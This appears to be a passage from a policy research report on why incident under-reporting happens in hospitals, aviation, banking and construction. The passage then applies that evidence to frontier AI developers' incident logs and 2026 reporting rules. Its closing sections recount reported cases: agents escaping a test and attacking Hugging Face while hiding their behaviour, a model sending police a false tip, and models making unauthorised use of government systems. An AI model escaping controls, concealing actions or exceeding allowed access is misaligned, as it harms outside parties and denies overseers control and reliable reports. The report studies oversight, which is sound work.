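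But dilution depends on the share of reports that are useful, which can fall even when the number of useful reports rises. Before an inspection, Italy's financial intelligence unit rated an average of 12 out of 22 reports per bank per quarter as high-risk, or 55%. Afterwards, it rated 19 out of 40 as high-risk, or 47%. These averages are not adjusted for other differences, and the paper's table appears to swap some labels, so they are only a reason for doubt. All four authors also worked for the Bank of Italy or its intelligence unit. Both carry out the inspections, and the unit also rates the reports.

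Italian banks also grade the risk of each transaction they report from 1 to 5, which the bank in Takáts's model cannot do. Honest grades would let investigators set aside the weak suspicions, but banks rated about 65% of their reports as high-risk, while the intelligence unit gave that rating to about 50%.

Even weak reports from banks may have value if they deter criminals. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) shows in a theoretical model that accuracy and deterrence can conflict. Incident reporting lacks this benefit because extra reports do not deter honest mistakes.

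Dutch hospitals had an episode that resembles crying wolf. At the end of 2015, the national media gave sustained coverage to unreported sentinel events at an academic hospital in Utrecht. Hospitals across the country reported 958 sentinel events in 2015, 1,272 in 2016 and 1,035 in 2017. An inspector told de Kam and colleagues that many of the 2016 events turned out not to qualify. The inspectors' workload also grew, and another inspector said that the team had no time to ask what all the events meant or how other hospitals could learn from them.

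To describe incident reports, the banking model must include the risk of punishment, because a nurse may be reporting her own mistake, whereas a bank reports its customers. Pressure to report more should therefore mainly produce reports that blame nobody. A regulator could receive many more reports while staff still keep quiet about their own errors.

### Frank discussion outside the record

Staff who expect a regulator to read their reports might save their real opinions for conversations and unofficial messages. The evidence for this is a few scattered cases, none of which compares what the same people wrote before and after a regulator gained access.

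The clearest gap between speech and writing was among the Dutch inspectors. At a meeting that Kok and colleagues observed, the chair exclaimed "This is a bad analysis!" and complained that the hospital had not improved despite earlier help. Yet the inspectors worded their letters carefully and felt it was usually best not to be too harsh. They did this to encourage hospitals, not because they feared an outside reader. Still, the example shows that a document can be much milder than the discussion behind it.

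Hospitals' reports can also omit disagreement. Two investigators told de Kam and colleagues that when staff involved in an event rejected the investigation team's findings or recommendations, the team would consider the objections and correct errors but otherwise keep its own version. An inspector may therefore never learn that those staff disagreed with the final report.

Another public body may withhold information, as Danish accident investigators did after 1997, but they were reacting to public disclosure rather than a regulator's access.

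Fear can also make people want more in writing, as with the West Virginia nurses who wanted doctors' orders written down after the Vaught verdict. People may choose between writing and speaking based on whether a record would protect or expose them, so greater access would not necessarily move every kind of discussion off the record.

### What a supervisor could detect from the reports alone

Over-reporting is the easiest of these effects to detect. A supervisor who rates every report, as the Italian intelligence unit does, can see whether the share worth acting on falls as the total rises. A broader definition of a reportable event would produce the same pattern, so the supervisor would have to rule that out first.

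Late reports are harder to interpret, because the rules may allow delay. *Involving Patients and Families in the Analysis of Suicides*, a study of Dutch mental healthcare, explains that care providers must report a sentinel event within three working days. If they are unsure whether an event qualifies, they have six weeks to investigate and then another three working days to report. A report that arrives in the seventh week may reflect honest doubt or reluctance to report. A hospital that takes this long much more often than similar hospitals should be asked why.

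Supervisors can detect only some defensive writing. They may notice that a hospital uses the same phrases in every report or always blames the same harmless causes. An inspector with medical training may spot a gap in the account. Kok and colleagues think closer attention to the medical details might have exposed the omission in the closed case sooner. But if the account is consistent without the missing fact, the inspector needs the patient's file or another witness to discover the omission.

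A supervisor who only reads the reports would find it practically impossible to detect discussion that staff no longer write down. The supervisor would have to question staff or attend their meetings, where people might speak less freely with the supervisor there.

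## Which conditions go with fewer reports and which with more

Reporting fell sharply among Danish airline pilots in the late 1990s and among Dutch air traffic controllers after 2000. In both cases prosecutors could charge the people who reported, no law stopped prosecutors from using the reports, and the matter became public. In the other cases below, reports rose or at least did not visibly fall. The counts cover different things in different cases, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable. A question mark means the point is unclear.

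| Case | Who risked punishment | Could reports become public? | Did the law bar use against the reporter? | Could others discover a concealed event? | Did reporters hear back? | What happened to reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish airline pilots, 1996–99 | The pilot | Yes | No | Rarely | ? | Fell 61% |
| Danish aviation after the 2001 law | Few people who reported on time | No | Yes, for most breaches | Sometimes, from recordings | Yes, at Naviair | Rose; losses of separation at Naviair about tripled |
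| Dutch controllers, 2000–02 | The controller | The trial was public | No | Sometimes, from recordings | ? | Fell 42%, recovered by 2004 |
| Dutch controllers' public register, from 2014 | The controller, for intent or gross negligence | Yes, in LVNL's words | Mostly | Often, for serious events | ? | No count; LVNL saw no loss of trust |
| Norwegian hospitals, 2012 | Nobody, on the basis of these reports | As learning notes | Yes | Injuries, from patient records | Yes, often to little use | More than quadrupled; grave events rose little |
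| US hospitals after the Vaught verdict, 2022 | The nurse | The trial was public | Only in lawsuits | Sometimes, from records | ? | Rose at two organisations, which gave no figures |
| Dutch hospitals' serious incidents, 2009–18 | The hospital | ? | ? | Sometimes, by relatives | Yes, from inspectors | Doubled |
| Boeing, early 2024 | The company | ? | ? | Often, from the aircraft | ? | More than six times as many |
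| Italian mutual banks, 2010–17 | The bank and its directors | Only sanctions | No | Yes, from loan files | ? | Recorded bad loans rose 3.6% |

Reporting does not always fall when legal protection is absent, as the two American hospital organisations show. Both clear falls occurred in small groups of aviation staff, so they may not be typical of large hospitals.

### Conditions that changed together

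The Danish pilots, the Dutch controllers and Vaught all faced publicity and the risk of punishment at the same time. The Dutch register is the only case in which publicity changed while legal protection stayed the same, and LVNL has published no count that would show the register's effect.

Denmark and Norway also each combined two remedies, legal protection and easier reporting. Reports rose in both countries, but we can't tell from this which remedy mattered more, or whether either would have worked alone. A country that changed only its law or only its reporting forms would be much more informative.

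### How employers treat people who report

Some research in construction and health care comes closer to testing one condition at a time. The best of it concerns the employer.

Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) studied 38 construction firms working on one large site in the north-western United States. According to *Topics in Construction Safety and Health*, a CPWR bibliography of safety research, they used data from 1,390 employees to assess each firm's safety climate, roughly how seriously employees thought the firm took safety. They then compared the injury logs that federal law requires firms to keep with medical claims to a site-wide insurance scheme.

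The firms logged 3.11 injuries a year per 100 workers and left out another 10.90 that belonged in the logs, about 78% of the total. Firms with a poor safety climate omitted 81% of eligible injuries and firms with a good one omitted 47%, so the reporting rate was nearly three times as high where the climate was good (53% against 19%). The 47% figure is probably less certain than the 81%. If the percentages are simple totals, an overall omission rate of 78% means that firms with a good climate accounted for only about a tenth of the injuries.

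All these firms had to keep the same log for the same regulator, so a difference in access cannot explain the gap. They might all have recorded more injuries if no regulator could read the log, but conditions inside the firms clearly mattered a great deal. The comparison mainly shows whether firms recorded injuries, not whether workers reported them, because every injury in it had already led to a medical claim. Injuries that workers hid from everyone appear in neither the logs nor the claims. A poor safety climate also does not necessarily involve punishment, since a careless firm may simply neglect its paperwork.

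CPWR also summarises a survey in which Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) asked 1,020 apprentice carpenters directly about punishment. Reporting of injuries was 50% less prevalent where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt. Rewards for a good safety record had little association with reporting. However, the apprentices were judging how often people at their workplace reported injuries, and those with harsh employers may assume that colleagues keep quiet.

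In a later survey of 1,155 carpenters in Washington State, more than three-quarters felt they could report an injury to their supervisor without retribution, but nearly half thought it best not to report minor injuries. Non-reporting was much more common where workers thought management handled safety unjustly.

When workers explain why they did not report an injury, they mention their employer far more than the state. Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013), in *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*, received replies from 135 union plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, 36 of whom had at some time left an injury unreported. Of those 36, 26 had considered the injury too small, nine feared that contractors would not hire them again, and eight feared losing their current job. None of the 21 reasons on the questionnaire mentioned a regulator, so respondents could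 not choose that reason. However, the researchers had drawn up the list partly from discussions with other workers, who evidently had not made much of regulators. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a Korean study, cites research in which fear for their careers was also among the most common reasons US Army personnel gave for not reporting injuries.

Bahadori, Ravangard and colleagues (2013) surveyed 83 nurses at an Iranian hospital for *The Factors Affecting the Refusal of Reporting on Medication Errors*, but their figures on fear of legal consequences contradict each other. The average scores suggest that this fear matters about as much as managers who only look for culprits (3.68 and 3.67, on a scale where 5 means strong agreement). Yet in the breakdown of answers, 57 of 81 nurses disagreed that they feared legal consequences. Either the labels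 or the scores must be reversed, and if the scores are, most of these nurses were not afraid of legal consequences.

### Better-led teams and recorded errors

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts how the management researcher Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that better-led hospital units had more detected drug errors, though she had expected fewer. Investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals, reviewing patients' charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. The units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient days. Rates tended to be higher where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74.

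Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to disclose errors. Splitting the errors by source supports this. Errors known only from staff reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, while the correlation for errors that also turned up in the chart review was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If the better-led units had made many more mistakes, the chart review should have found more of them. A second researcher, who had not seen the error data, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit.

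With only eight units, though, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. The survey question closest to the dispute asked whether mistakes were held against people. Units where staff said no had somewhat more detected errors, but this correlation (0.44) was not significant either. The study is therefore better evidence that the local manager matters than that removing punishment does.

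Later research has not settled the matter. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of psychological safety, the belief that people can speak frankly at work. Five found a significant link with some measure of patient safety, but the links ran in different directions. In a study of 318 American hospital employees and another of 580 Belgian nurses, teams with more psychological safety reported fewer errors. They may have made fewer errors or disclosed a smaller share of them.

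One of the nine studies gave 78 radiation oncology staff descriptions of an incident and several near misses. Staff who felt safer were more willing to report, and for near misses this effect was stronger the closer the event came to harming the patient. Feeling safe may therefore make the least difference for the trivial near misses that are easiest to hide. These cases were hypothetical, and *Psychological Safety as a Mediator of the Relationship Between Inclusive Leadership* (Lee and Dahinten, 2021) also measured the intentions of 526 Korean nurses rather than their actual behavior.

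### Feedback, ease of reporting and anonymity

Hospitals that visibly use incident reports tend to receive more of them. Fujita, Seto and colleagues (2021), in *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, surveyed 603 Japanese hospitals, which received an average of about four internal reports per bed each year. Hospitals that analysed events with root cause analysis, which traces an event to its underlying causes, had 1.33 more reports per bed than hospitals with no specific method. Those that turned reported events into manuals or case studies had 0.70 more. Both figures allow for hospital size and type.

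Two other uses of the reports, training based on reported events and regular statistics about them, were not significantly associated with the number of reports. The analysis tested 26 factors, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Causation may also run the other way, because a hospital that already receives many reports has more reason to set up a careful system for analysing them.

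The same survey covered unexpected deaths, which Japanese hospitals must report to a national body, although there is no explicit penalty for not doing so. None of the ways of using reports was significantly associated with whether a hospital had reported such a death in the previous two years. But the odds that a hospital had reported one were about twice as high where the person in charge of patient safety also looked for problems among reported complications. Fujita and colleagues suggest that staff expect little good to come from reporting a death that may end in a lawsuit. If they are right, feedback encourages reports of minor events but is not enough for serious ones, which somebody has to look for.

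Feedback also differed between two divisions of a Canadian teaching hospital that used the same electronic reporting system. *Incident reporting systems* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016) draws on interviews with 85 staff. In general internal medicine, individual managers investigated reports, the staff who filed them heard little afterwards, and most reports concerned falls and medication errors that had already happened. In obstetrics and neonatology, a team from several professions investigated, staff received feedback in several ways, and they typically reported near misses and poor communication. But the divisions also differed in how much lawsuits influenced their work, in joint training, and in whether staff or senior management had introduced the system, so the interviews cannot show how much feedback contributed to the difference in reporting.

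Knowing how to report seems to matter more than recent safety training. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* found that under-reporting was 56% more common among nurses who could describe the reporting procedure only vaguely (42% of the sample). Recent safety training made no measurable difference, but 85% of the nurses had received some, so there were few untrained nurses for comparison. Nurses who have reported before will also know the procedure better, which could explain part of the 56% difference. Trials that change the procedure would be stronger evidence, but a Cochrane review cited in the study found only seven eligible studies of interventions, most of them not randomised.

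There is even less evidence on anonymity. Fujita and colleagues list anonymous reporting among the measures that earlier research linked to more reports, but the first table has no case in which only anonymity changed.

### Grading the conditions

The next table grades the evidence for each condition. "Well supported" means comparisons from more than one setting agree, though they may not prove a cause. "Suggestive" means the evidence points one way but other explanations remain serious. "Untested" means none of these cases or studies varied the condition on its own.

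| Condition | Direction | Grade | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers punish or treat unfairly people who report | Fewer reports | Well supported | Bad employers differ in other ways |
| Inspectors can check entries against other records | More complete records | Well supported for bank loans, untested for near misses | A bank's loss is not one person's confession |
| Prosecutors charge individuals | Fewer reports | Suggestive | One small series fell; two Dutch airlines saw no fall |
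| Outsiders can obtain and publish original reports | Fewer reports | Suggestive | Danish pilots also risked prosecution |
| The law bars use of a report against its writer | More reports | Suggestive | Reporting became easier at the same time |
| Reporters see that something follows | More reports | Suggestive | Surveys and interviews, no trials |
| Staff find reporting easy and know how to do it | More reports | Suggestive | Regular reporters learn the procedure |
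| Nobody can identify the writer | Unclear | Untested | Other protections came with it |
| A regulator reads reports but neither punishes nor publishes | Unclear | Untested | No comparison with similar staff whose reports stayed inside |

### Has reading alone ever reduced reports?

None of these cases shows that regulator access alone, without publication or punishment, reduced reporting. The closest examples are the FAA's first reporting programme and the Norwegian scheme before 2012, but in both the regulator could also punish the people who reported. Obstetric units that the Norwegian regulator was already worried about reported slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance.

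However, Danish reporting grew after 2001, and American airline employees report to their committees, even though a regulator reads the reports in both countries. We can't compare staff whose reports went to the regulator with similar staff, under the same protection, whose reports stayed with the employer in either case, so access may have discouraged some reports even where the total rose.

Under the earlier decision rule, a regulator that only reads reports should not affect whether staff file them, because the expected punishment p·s stays the same. Predicting that it will deter staff requires a further assumption, and the more plausible one is that staff do not believe the regulator's promise not to punish them. Suppose again that nobody else can discover an error, with b = 1 and s = 20. A nurse who sees a one-in-15 chance that the regulator will break its promise expects a punishment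 of 1.33, which exceeds b, and so stays silent even if the regulator would have kept its promise.

Beliefs of this kind can outlast the rules that caused them. A nurse leader told Hewitt and colleagues that she had grown up "petrified" of making an error because three medication errors supposedly led to discipline, though she was not sure this had ever been true. By the time of the interviews, most nurses accepted that the system was not punitive, but doctors were more sceptical.

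Alternatively, people may dislike strangers reading about their mistakes. Of the 36 construction workers who had hidden an injury, six worried that foremen would call them complainers and five worried about co-workers. Embarrassment does keep some people quiet, but these workers feared the opinion of people they saw every day. A distant official who reads a report without names may embarrass them much less.

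A moderate effect could also have gone unnoticed. LVNL's series is so small that a fall much smaller than two-fifths could easily be due to chance. Chance would rarely change a national total as large as Denmark's by even 5%, but new forms, campaigns and changes in traffic can easily change it by more than that. If a regulator's access discouraged one report in ten, none of these series would reliably show it.

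The evidence therefore does not establish whether staff report less simply because a regulator reads their reports. A regulator could test this by randomly choosing which hospitals send it their reports of minor incidents, giving staff at every hospital in the test the same legal protection, and comparing each hospital's internal log with its patients' records. The comparison would not detect unreported near misses that left no trace in those records.

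### Which results get told

A sharp fall in reports is more likely to be publicised than no change. The fall at LVNL is described in industry guides, journalism and a publication by the prosecutors themselves, but we know that the two Dutch airlines saw no fall only because Houtman asked them. By the earlier calculation, chance would produce a gap as large as LVNL's about one time in 40, and half of those gaps would be falls. Among 40 similar organisations where nothing had changed, the probability that at least one would see such a fall is therefore about 40%. Other evidence supports the Dutch case, but a collection of only striking cases will include some falls that happened by chance.

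An increase in reports after a reform may also have another cause. Governments tend to reform a reporting scheme when it is doing badly, as Denmark did in 2001, and an unusually low count often recovers without help.

Most of the figures come from organisations with a stake in what they show. LVNL, Naviair and Boeing supplied their own counts, and they benefit if the public believes that punishment silences staff or that their own reporting channels work. Staff at bank supervisors and the Dutch health inspectorate wrote much of the research on inspection, and those bodies benefit if inspection is found to be useful. The resulting errors may not cancel out, and hardly anyone gains from publishing counts that stayed the same.

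Surveys have a different weakness, because people who hide incidents may also avoid questions about hiding them. Only 19% of the Japanese hospitals, 22% of the construction workers and 55% of the staff in Edmondson's study replied. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, found that estimates of under-reporting varied with how researchers measured it. The 81% missing at badly run construction firms and the 91% missing in Norwegian obstetric units therefore don't show that builders report more honestly than midwives. Both figures are still harder to distort than most of the others, because researchers checked the reports against insurance claims or a birth register that existed for another purpose.

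## Who can see AI developers' incident records, and how the incidents of 2026 came to light

At the end of 2026, no regulator in the United States or the European Union routinely read the incident logs of frontier AI developers. Officials saw what companies chose to send them or were legally required to report, and the requirements did not cover at least one of the year's most serious incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. Neither gives officials the right to inspect a company's own records.

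### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

The table sets out the main rules. A question mark means the point is unclear.

| Rule | What developers report | Recipient and deadline | Confidentiality | Can officials open the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days after discovery; 24 hours to an authority if lives are in imminent danger | Exempt from public records requests | The Act gives no such right |
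| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | A new state office, 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | ? | ? |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | Officials have a duty of confidentiality | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| US federal practices, since October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses, voluntarily | Two federal centres, no fixed deadline | Silent on legal privilege | No |

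California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), sets a high threshold for a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds it defines require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

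In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Nobody seems to have been hurt, so probably only the fourth definition could have applied. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes two legal researchers, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who cite findings by the nonprofit METR that the agents "took steps to hide their behavior" from OpenAI's staff. Whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement. Even a company with no fear of reporting could therefore have left the incident unreported in good faith, much as hospital staff leave out injuries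 they don't think meet the definition.

SB 53 keeps reports away from the press but does not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it. It also protects employees from retaliation when they warn of catastrophic danger, but this does not guarantee that an engineer can admit their own mistake without being punished.

In New York, the same office will monitor incidents and enforce the law. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call this office DIGIT and argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. The FAA abandoned a similar arrangement when it asked NASA to collect pilots' reports, although in New York companies file the reports, not individuals.

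The EU has the strongest powers to inspect developers' records. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, which would probably include an incident log, and can evaluate a model itself. But it has to request documents case by case, and it gained its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Companies that sign a code of practice must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and serious damage to health or property within 15 days.

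OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident under European reporting rules. California's equivalent rules would not have required a report. According to GovAI, however, the European rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Chinese officials have more power over companies but may not see much more. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the government has sent representatives of two agencies to AI laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. But many of the people with the technical knowledge to judge these models work at private research institutes, which have no authority to examine a company's internal logs.

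### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, according to Delo. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) joined a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the accord as a one-page document with no enforceable federal requirements. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, outside audits or evaluations, and a board-level committee, but it sets no duty to notify a regulator.

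Ten days later, Anthropic told the government that its models had made unauthorised use of government and other systems during testing. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump had just set up, replied that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the full statement, which calls notification "not optional" but names no penalty for failing to notify. No statute backs the demand, so it is best understood as a warning.

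The Force expected Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, rather than only report confidentially to officials, and it expected all companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has opened an industry-wide investigation into AI companies. A developer that reports an incident to the Force is therefore also telling someone who could take action against it, and it has no intermediary comparable to NASA to report to instead.

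The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, was assigned to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and other problems.

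When the Force met again on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials at the meeting also considered relief from legal liability, but accounts differ on who would receive it. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a summary of a Bloomberg story by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, says the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, perhaps longer, because the old enforcement standards might deter companies from sharing information.

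Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for organisations that suffer attacks when AI overwhelms their defences. CNA likewise refers to providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. If so, a company in Hugging Face's position might benefit, but one in OpenAI's would not. Protecting victims gives a developer no added reason to admit its own failure.

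Congress has moved more slowly. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline European pilots have. The accord's signatories told the White House that they would set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from December, adds that they want an independent committee overseeing those teams to meet by 31 January 2027.

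### The voluntary practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Such an incident counts whether or not the agent affects anyone outside the company. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count as a control incident on that ground.

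This definition is much broader than California's. It includes events during training and testing and doesn't require an injury. The federal practices separately define a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify. But the federal practices are voluntary, unlike California's rule, which is law.

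Companies that follow the practices would also keep a much better record. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists what they should preserve, including timestamped, tamper-resistant logs that let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, which tools it used and how it reasoned. After meeting their legal duties, companies should voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as identify the system it got into.

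The same article, written by lawyers, points out that the document doesn't mention legal privilege. It suggests that companies run their investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that litigants cannot easily obtain them. This ordinary advice shows how a report can lose detail before any regulator has misused it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that lawyers worry because a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

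Developers also have to trust whoever receives their reports. NIST's centre, known as CAISSI, has a budget of about $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over the centre's findings, while others think the move could bring it more prominence and money. A company considering a voluntary report has a more practical concern, that information it gives to a technical centre might reach officials with very different purposes.

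MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guidance on incident response and to examine how logging and information sharing need to change for AI.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside an AI developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the idea in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. If Anthropic does this, the evaluators will see far more than any regulator does under SB 53, and could ask the engineer who wrote a log entry what the entry left out.

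But Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, funding and reporting. The reporting standards matter most here because they would determine whether an evaluator who finds an unreported incident can tell a regulator or the public, or only the company. Staff would have reason to behave differently in each case.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies were already business partners and have had a joint business group since they announced their partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work while having other significant business with the developer. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove that particular conflict.

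Evaluators who take no fee may still depend on the company's goodwill. METR assessed one of Anthropic's models under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR also helped document the Hugging Face incident. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, outsiders examined that incident only with OpenAI's consent, and no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create such an agency.

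### How each incident became known

The next table compares when incidents happened with when someone outside the developer learned of them. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and the dates for Anthropic's July disclosure come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

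| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Who brought it to light | Time from event to disclosure or notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, publicly, on 16 July | 3 days |
| Anthropic models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | ? | Anthropic, publicly, on 30 July | Up to 3 or 4 months |
| OpenAI agent gains access to Australian government data | June | August | OpenAI told the government in mid-September | About 3 months |
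| Anthropic model sends police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder | July | Late September | Anthropic told the police in early October | 2 to 3 months |
| Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October | About 5 months for the first |
| Meta agents hack an outside party | ? | ? | Reports after the Hugging Face case | ? |

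Hugging Face, the victim, went public four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. In the visa case, by contrast, the State Department received 20 incomplete applications, apparently without realising where they came from. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but used the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

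In Australia the agent reached data held by Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, and three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the Guardian, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy minor. His government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and plans a new AI safety regulator. It will consider requiring developers to report incidents within fixed times, and making it a criminal offence for them to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. If Australia adopts both measures without protecting what companies report, those companies will be in the same position as the Dutch air traffic controllers in 2000.

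Independent researchers found some of the other cases. CNA reports that developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, and sometimes only after researchers had discovered them. GovAI also lists government evaluators as a source, although none of the dated cases in the table first came to light through one.

Most of the delay seems to have come before the developers noticed the incidents. The false tip in Philadelphia went undetected for roughly two months or more, and Anthropic then took at most a couple of weeks to tell the police, who criticised both delays. OpenAI took one to three months to learn of the Australian incident, then two to six weeks to notify the government. Fear of a regulator can explain only the delay in reporting, unless it also makes a company search its logs less carefully. However, the dates of discovery come from the companies, and an outsider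 would need the logs to check them.

### Why other developers disclosed after July

Anthropic made its first disclosure two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, and other companies followed. Matias and Zhang write that developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. One explanation is that they learned from the Hugging Face case what to look for. A machine-generated log can hold evidence of an incident for months before anyone reads the relevant entries, whereas evidence of a nurse's near miss is lost if she doesn't write it down.

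Developers may also have decided that secrecy had become riskier. Under the earlier decision rule, let b = 1, p = 0.1, s = 20 and c = 50, and suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will discover a concealed incident. The left side is 1.5 and the right side is 2, so the company keeps quiet. If journalists and researchers start looking and raise the chance to 5%, the left side becomes 3.5 and the company discloses. Third, admitting an incident may do less damage once a competitor has had a worse one, which would lower s. The sequence fits all of these explanations.

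We cannot tell from the 2026 disclosures whether regulator access discourages candid reporting, because access did not change. No regulator routinely read these companies' logs before or after July. No one outside the companies has a full list of incidents either, so we cannot calculate what share of them developers reported.

The events of October are a closer test of how developers respond to harsh treatment. Anthropic reported its own incidents, and within a day or so the Super Intelligence Force publicly described them as "fraudulent" use of government systems and warned the whole industry about late notification. Other developers could have concluded that they should report faster or say less. A researcher could compare the speed and detail of disclosures before and after 9 October. But the federal practices appeared a week later and the talk of liability relief followed within five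 weeks, so even a clear change would be hard to attribute to the rebuke.

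## What the evidence implies for reading AI developers' logs

When an AI agent breaks out of a test, the developer can end up with both a machine-generated log of the agent's commands, the systems it reached and the times, and a written account by employees of why the controls failed and who had doubts beforehand. The findings from banking apply fairly well to the log, while those from hospitals and aviation are more relevant to the employees' account.

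A bank examiner can find a bad loan even if no loan officer admits to it, and a supervisor with access to machine records could likewise find a break-out. But only a person can tell the supervisor that an engineer had misgivings about the test, or approved it without reading the settings, because the records won't show either.

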